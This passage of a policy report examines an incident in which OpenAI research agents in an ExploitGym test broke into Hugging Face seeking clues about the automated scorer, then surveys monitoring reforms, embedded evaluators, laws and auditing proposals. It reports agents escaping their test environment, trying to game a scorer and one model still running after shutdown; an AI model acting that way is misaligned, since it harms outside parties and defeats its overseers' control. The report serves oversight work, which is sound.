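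OpenAI and METR also explain the attack differently. OpenAI first said the models wanted test solutions from Hugging Face. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers and mainly sought clues about how the automated scorer worked. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed the scorer would reject an answer obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's August summary describes this too, but still calls looking up solutions a primary cause. The scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

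That weakness in the scorer may also explain why models seem to have passed more tasks than should be possible. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken in the intended way. OpenAI reports that its models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. If the estimate is right and a similar share of tasks cannot be solved as intended, models must have passed at least 70 or so of those tasks in some other way. The estimate may instead be too high. Scores alone can't show which explanation is right, because they don't record how a model got each answer.

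The accounts also differ on less important details. OpenAI counts 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials, while METR mentions two. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but Fortune and a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, start it on 7 July. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, which probably explains the later start date.

All these accounts come from the two companies, the investigators OpenAI invited, and journalists or other commentators. None is an official finding by a body that could compel OpenAI to produce evidence.

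### Changes to monitoring and response

Before the incident, OpenAI's automated monitoring of written reasoning focused on its staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and aims to cover every use in which a model has access to tools.

OpenAI wants monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This rule makes stopping the default when people are unsure, which is an improvement on 27 June, when the on-call staff understood much of what the agents were doing and let the test continue.

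OpenAI is also developing a way to halt tests across the company, and a system that stops them automatically if nobody answers a page. It needs both, because on 19 July it took more than five and a half hours after the first alert to begin stopping ExploitGym, and ten days later it shut down another version from the same family of research models that it had found still running.

A new response plan will define which behaviour requires escalation, which teams must take part and who can order a shutdown. The plan should make it less likely that leaders handling an outage are unaware of a message board that another team knows about.

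OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitors using examples from this incident, so detecting the same behaviour is an easy test. A better test would use incidents that the monitors' designers had not seen.

The plan does not specify how long OpenAI will keep its logs, commit to an exact time for each action, or explain how OpenAI will protect the logs from agents that try to alter them. An internal group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board review the remedies, which METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess.

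## Who can audit a frontier AI developer, and with which methods

METR and Redwood had six days to investigate OpenAI's agents, largely on OpenAI's terms. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give embedded evaluators longer and deeper access. These are outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models, records and staff. The White House has added a voluntary accord, California has sued OpenAI, and several laws on frontier AI are in force or forthcoming.

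### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed evaluators in his company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised the same. Yet on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors, and one idea under discussion was to have company staff watch the evaluators at work. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic responded that the account did not describe all of its discussions.

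Ten days later METR got better terms from Anthropic. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

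Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more freedom after the review. Starting cautiously with a new evaluator is reasonable, but an evaluator that hopes to move up a tier has a reason to go easy on the company in its first report.

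OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research and Transluce have published some of their own terms. In the table, "alignment" means whether a model does what its developers intend.

| Assessor | Subject | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
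| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire will publish some of them |

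In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public therefore won't learn what Transluce finds in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the July attack.

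OpenAI's rule on interviews could cause more trouble. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule guards against mistaken gossip. But Boeing's reviewers learned about fear of retaliation mainly from employees, and a company is unlikely to confirm that its staff have that fear.

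Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He is right about the announced terms, at least for Transluce. He also notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this. The lack of compulsion also limits what an evaluator can do if OpenAI refuses a request. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, and it can complain in public, but it can't fine OpenAI or make it hand over a document.

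### The White House accord and the laws

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the four layers a company should have under the accord: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the auditors' reports. The accord doesn't specify who should audit or what they should test, and no federal agency supervises it.

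In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated national-security agreements with companies points to the accord's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, which creates no obligation that a company could breach. They use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to set standards. The accord has still had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as a reason for the November assessments. A new federal "Super Intelligence Force" is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

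State and European laws are more specific about incidents than about audits. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework but does not require an outside audit. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. The Act also protects employees who report catastrophic risks and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

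Most of the definition of a critical incident in California's Act depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm, so an intrusion that hurts nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, might fall outside it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Illinois is due to introduce annual audits from 2028, which would give outside auditors a legal basis that California's Act does not.

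The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act, under which the European Commission can impose fines. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company believes it meets both the code and the Californian law. The code's deadline for an initial incident report depends on the harm:

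- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm

These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved, so they would not have helped OpenAI notice its agents any sooner in July. The code also asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture. One sign of such a culture is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

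On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI without waiting for an audit. He used the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which was written for AI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the July attack the predictable result of OpenAI's internal culture. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that he wants a court to order the company to test its models safely and to pay for its violations.

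These are allegations, and at least one detail is in dispute. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but in OpenAI's timeline its staff found the link in the agents' files. A court could settle this because it can order OpenAI to produce records and its managers to testify, which no embedded evaluator can do. But a court examines whether a company broke the law, and it may take years to decide.

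### The *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal

The accord does not specify what an auditor should do. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had proposed that outside auditors use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. If a company claims that a monitor reads every agent's log, for example, verification would establish whether it does, and evaluation would establish whether that is good enough.

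The proposal covers companies whose models are no more than a year behind the most capable ones, and concentrates on models whose inner workings the company keeps private. Auditors would examine four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour by the model
- theft of models or users' data
- social harms, such as addiction to AI

The danger from an AI model depends partly on the developer's computers, software and decision-making, so testing the model alone is not enough. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

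Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1, which they recommend as a starting point for every frontier developer, matches the best evaluations being done in January 2026. Those evaluations relied heavily on information from the company and supported conclusions mainly about particular systems. Level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, uses more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and takes a broader view of its risks. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet.

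METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on OpenAI, which had selected the transcripts that METR started with. METR's new access at Anthropic looks closer to level 2, but it excludes model architecture, so Anthropic still decides some of what METR must take on trust.

The proposed independence rules would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers. Standard terms would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers in either direction. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. OpenAI's protocols already include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

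Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine safety culture in depth at intervals, along with other parts of a company that change slowly. Automated checks would track whatever changes daily, and a serious incident or new release would trigger an extra review. Auditors could also interview staff and read governance records. Among cultural dangers, Brundage and colleagues single out groupthink and pressure on safety teams to approve a model early so that it ships on time.

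Culture may change faster than this schedule allows. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak". OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, a survey taken the month before might have been out of date within days, so dismissals of this kind should also trigger another review.

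Several of the people who wrote the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would all gain from a larger market for audits. That doesn't affect whether its arguments are sound, but a cost estimate for the same plan from someone with no financial interest in audits would be useful.

### A review panel, a survey and a monitor

Congress could order a review of AI developers as it ordered one of Boeing. It would have to pass a law giving reviewers access, because the accord does not let anyone impose a review on an unwilling company. It would also have to find qualified, independent reviewers. The Boeing panel could draw on other manufacturers and the regulator, but anyone who understands how to train a frontier model has probably worked for a developer, or for an evaluator that needs a developer's permission to work.

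A strict ban on such ties might leave a panel unable to follow the technical evidence. It would be better to admit some members with disclosed interests, as Congress did for Boeing, and balance them with people who have run reviews in aviation or nuclear power. The law should also let the panel choose its interviewees and speak to them without the company present.

A workforce survey would be quicker and cheaper. Reviewers could write their own questionnaire, as BP's panel did, and ask staff whether they agree with statements such as these:

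- I could ask for a training run to stop without harming my career.
- When a monitor raises an alert, someone with authority looks into it.
- My team delays a release if safety tests are unfinished.

Giving employees at every developer the same questionnaire would let outsiders compare companies and follow each one over time. An outside body would have to run it, and each company would have to agree in advance that it could not block the results. Apollo's current terms probably don't allow this, because OpenAI would have to confirm information from employees, including anonymous answers. Some important safety teams may also have fewer than 15 people, the minimum group size that BP's panel would report. Reviewers would need to interview those teams privately, which METR has asked developers to allow.

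A **fixed-term monitor** needs a list of promised changes and somebody who will act if the company does not make them. OpenAI has published its planned remedies for the July incident, but nobody outside the company has a mandate to follow them for several years. Apollo's announced term is four months and Transluce's is six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027, but it would cover alignment tests, which are only part of what went wrong.

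If California wins or settles its lawsuit, the resulting order could include an independent monitor who reports to the court. The monitor would have stronger backing than BP's monitor had, and should cover the whole company instead of one division.

### Peer review between competitors

AI developers have a weaker version of the shared interest that leads American nuclear companies to inspect one another's plants. An attack by one company's AI agents could bring lawsuits and stricter laws for the whole industry, but it might also send that company's customers to its competitors. A reactor operator in Ohio doesn't lose customers to one in South Carolina after an accident.

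Secrecy is another obstacle. AI companies have discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once, so they would be unlikely to welcome engineers from a competitor. The companies could begin such reviews with subjects that reveal little about how to build a better model, such as who can halt a test at night or how long the company keeps its logs.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), an Oxford study, concludes that voluntary bodies can play an important part in governing frontier AI. It draws four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and uses them to make two recommendations for national regulators and five for industry bodies, including the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies formed.

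The study uses regulatory documents, incident statistics and case histories, which is better support than analogy alone. But Simpson and colleagues chose two industries in which such bodies had been key to improving safety. Two successes can't show how often voluntary bodies fail, or whether aviation and nuclear power would have improved without a regulator backing those bodies. INPO, the nuclear companies' own body, is backed by the NRC and a mutual insurer. The accord gives AI companies regular meetings but no similar pressure from a regulator or insurer.

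Insurance could create some of the demand for audits. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers have excluded harm from AI because the risks are new and hard to estimate. They want governments to decide whether to allow such exclusions, and to require explicit cover for AI risks when buying from frontier developers. An insurer that had to pay for a future intrusion would have good reason to demand a peer review and read it carefully.

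### Monitoring agents as airlines monitor flights

Routine data monitoring is the older mechanism closest to what AI developers already do, since OpenAI logs its agents' work and has begun to monitor it automatically. Developers still lack a shared definition of the events they count, a shared place to compare those events, and an outside check that they find most of them.

Suppose two developers count escapes, meaning cases in which an agent reaches a system outside its test environment. An outside assessor secretly plants fake escapes in both developers' logs to find out how good their monitors are.

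| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs in a month | 2 million | 10 million |
| Escapes the company found | 12 | 30 |
| Escapes found per million runs | 6 | 3 |
| Planted escapes that its monitors caught | 90% | 30% |
| Estimated real escapes per million runs | 6.7 | 10 |

B reports half as many escapes as A but probably has more real ones per run, because its monitors catch only 30% of planted escapes. Dividing its reported rate of 3 by 0.3 gives an estimated rate of 10. A law or news report based on the reported rates alone would reward B for poor monitoring. This estimate may be too low, because planted escapes may be easier to spot than real ones, especially if an agent is trying to hide.

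METR has already done something like the planting step in a stress test of OpenAI's monitors, and the two organizations have provisionally agreed to another test. The next step would be a pooled system like the one US airlines share, run by a body that developers trust with their data. The system could hold counts and short descriptions instead of full transcripts, which may contain customers' information or trade secrets.

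An AI developer would also need an equivalent of the airlines' gatekeeper for the engineers who set up a test or dismissed an alert. Without one, an engineer whose test went wrong might prefer that nobody counted the event.

### Confidential reports from AI staff

NASA runs a reporting scheme for pilots that is separate from the regulator, and pilots who report promptly can avoid a fine. AI staff have no comparable scheme. California's law protects some employees from retaliation and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections help someone reporting a grave danger, but they do less for an engineer who wants to admit an ordinary mistake. Staff may also doubt that the channel is anonymous, as many did at Boeing.

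Somebody would therefore have to create an outside body to receive reports, remove names and publish the lessons, as NASA does for pilots. Developers would also have to agree not to discipline people for honest errors they report, and not to treat a report to that body as a leak. The October dismissals make this last point urgent. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, its staff need to know in advance which conversations with outsiders are allowed. Brundage and colleagues propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith safety research and auditing, and legislators could extend it to these reports.

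Anonymity is harder to preserve at frontier AI developers than in aviation. The United States has many thousands of airline pilots, and dozens of crews may fly the same approach in a day. Only a few people may know about a particular training run, so removing the name from a report won't hide who wrote it. The body collecting the reports might have to hold some until it had several of the same type, or publish only a general warning.

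Reuters reported that AI companies have often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers found them. On 16 September OpenAI promised to disclose incidents even when their significance was uncertain. That promise should lead to more reports, so an increase over the next year would not by itself mean that OpenAI's agents were behaving worse.

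### Competence when models write the code

Frontier developers now use their own models to write much of their software. Their engineers remain responsible for code they did not write, and may get less practice at the work they would have to do if the model failed or misled them. Airlines had a similar problem with the autopilot.

Evidence of lost skill among programmers is still thin. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial in which 52 mostly junior programmers used an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for those who coded by hand. The difference is sizeable but the sample is small, and the trial did not test whether, or how fast, experts who stop writing code lose skills they already have. If engineers resemble the 747 pilots in NASA's simulator, their skill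 at diagnosis may be the first thing to test.

Reviewers' time also limits how much code a company can check. For example, if four engineers can each spend 15 hours a week checking code and a proper check takes 20 minutes, they can check 180 changes a week. That is enough if they and their colleagues write 100 changes a week by hand, but if a model writes 500, they can properly check only 36 per cent. The company may then use a second model to check the first. This may help, but two models with similar training may overlook the same fault.

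No law requires a frontier developer to show that it has enough qualified people to run its tests, whereas a British nuclear site must show that it has enough qualified staff before it cuts a team. An equivalent rule for AI would start with a list of tasks that people must be able to do without a model's help, such as reading an agent's raw log, cutting off its network access and shutting down a run. The company would record who can do each task and test them in a drill twice a year. The drill should sometimes include an AI-written summary that leaves out the important event.

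Such rules would also help auditors, who need people inside the company who can answer their questions. The rules would cost money and slow some teams down. Auditors could ask for the list and the drill results without waiting for a law.

### Objections to auditing AI developers

No AI model has yet caused a disaster on the scale of those at Texas City or over the Potomac, and there are only a handful of frontier developers, so nobody can test whether a poor culture score predicts one. Some people therefore doubt that lessons from aviation apply to AI, and there is good reason to distrust anyone who predicts a disaster from such a score. Accident statistics matter less for finding specific faults. BP's engineers didn't need them to see that pressure trapped behind a rupture disc was dangerous. There are also many smaller events to learn from. Bonta counts the Hugging Face attack as one of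 80 known incidents at OpenAI, though he has an interest in a high number and "incident" has no agreed meaning.

A more serious difficulty is the lack of an agreed standard to audit a company against. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Evaluators have begun to standardize the conditions they work under. Transluce will describe its terms using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, which makes assessments easier to compare but doesn't settle how safe a developer has to be.

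Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) avoids part of the problem by testing developers' own safety claims. One claim in Apollo's pilot with OpenAI is that training did not encourage models to subvert their controls. Apollo can look for evidence against this without waiting for an international standard. However, a company can make an audit easier by claiming less. Apollo tries to falsify the claims as well as verify them, which guards against the one-sided search for evidence that can undermine a safety case.

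In a 2023 paper on building a culture of safety for AI, David Manheim argued that the field lacks things older industries could take for granted. People who work on AI disagree about which risks deserve priority, and they have few standard safety practices. He added that cultures are hard to change in any industry. The disagreement about risks is the most difficult point to answer. Refinery workers agree that an explosion is bad, but one AI researcher may worry about extinction and another about false medical advice. People who mean different things by "safety" could therefore give the same answer when a survey asks whether it comes first.

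James Reason's approach breaks safety culture into practices that reviewers can check one at a time, which makes some review possible now despite disagreement about AI risks. Researchers who disagree about extinction can still agree that someone should investigate an alert and that a person who honestly reports an error should keep their job. Reviewers can't use these practices to decide which risks a company should care about most, which is a question for legislators as much as for auditors.

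Trade secrets are an obstacle because information that reveals a risk can sometimes also help a competitor. For example, details of how a company rewarded its models during training are commercially valuable and may explain why the models cheat. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to attack their systems. An auditor could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement, and publish only a conclusion.

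Withholding an audit's evidence works if readers can trust the conclusions without seeing it, as readers of the Boeing panel's report had to. METR and Transluce both have the right to say publicly that a redaction weakened their findings, which is a modest but useful safeguard. Apollo Research has similar rights, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency".

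Audits may also be too slow. If a company releases a new model every two months and an audit takes four, the report will describe a model that the company has replaced twice. But some features of a company, such as who can stop a test and whether staff fear reprisal, are likely to outlast several models. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding, so that it lapses automatically when the company changes something the finding depended on. People would then at least know not to rely on an outdated report. Embedded evaluators can start sooner because they are already working inside the company when a new model arrives.

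The last objection is that auditors depend on the companies they judge. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic also pays for the work of Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a developer should be its embedded evaluator, which would rule out Accenture regardless of the quality of its work.

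Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. METR and Transluce are non-profits, and Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and a desk. Refusing money removes one source of pressure, but a developer may still not invite back an evaluator that upsets it, as METR acknowledged in August. Donations may not pay for enough evaluators, and the same few organisations already serve both Anthropic and OpenAI.

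Brundage and colleagues want governments to create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress set up that board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit American companies, after accountants had approved the books of the energy company Enron. The AI board would be a non-profit that writes standards for the government to approve and can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Developers could then no longer hire whichever auditor was most lenient, and auditors would answer to the board as well as to their clients.

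The board could discipline an auditor who missed an obvious fault, but it could not make a developer open its files unless a law also required the audit. Some members of Congress have proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. Security is narrower than safety culture, and the bill is still under debate.
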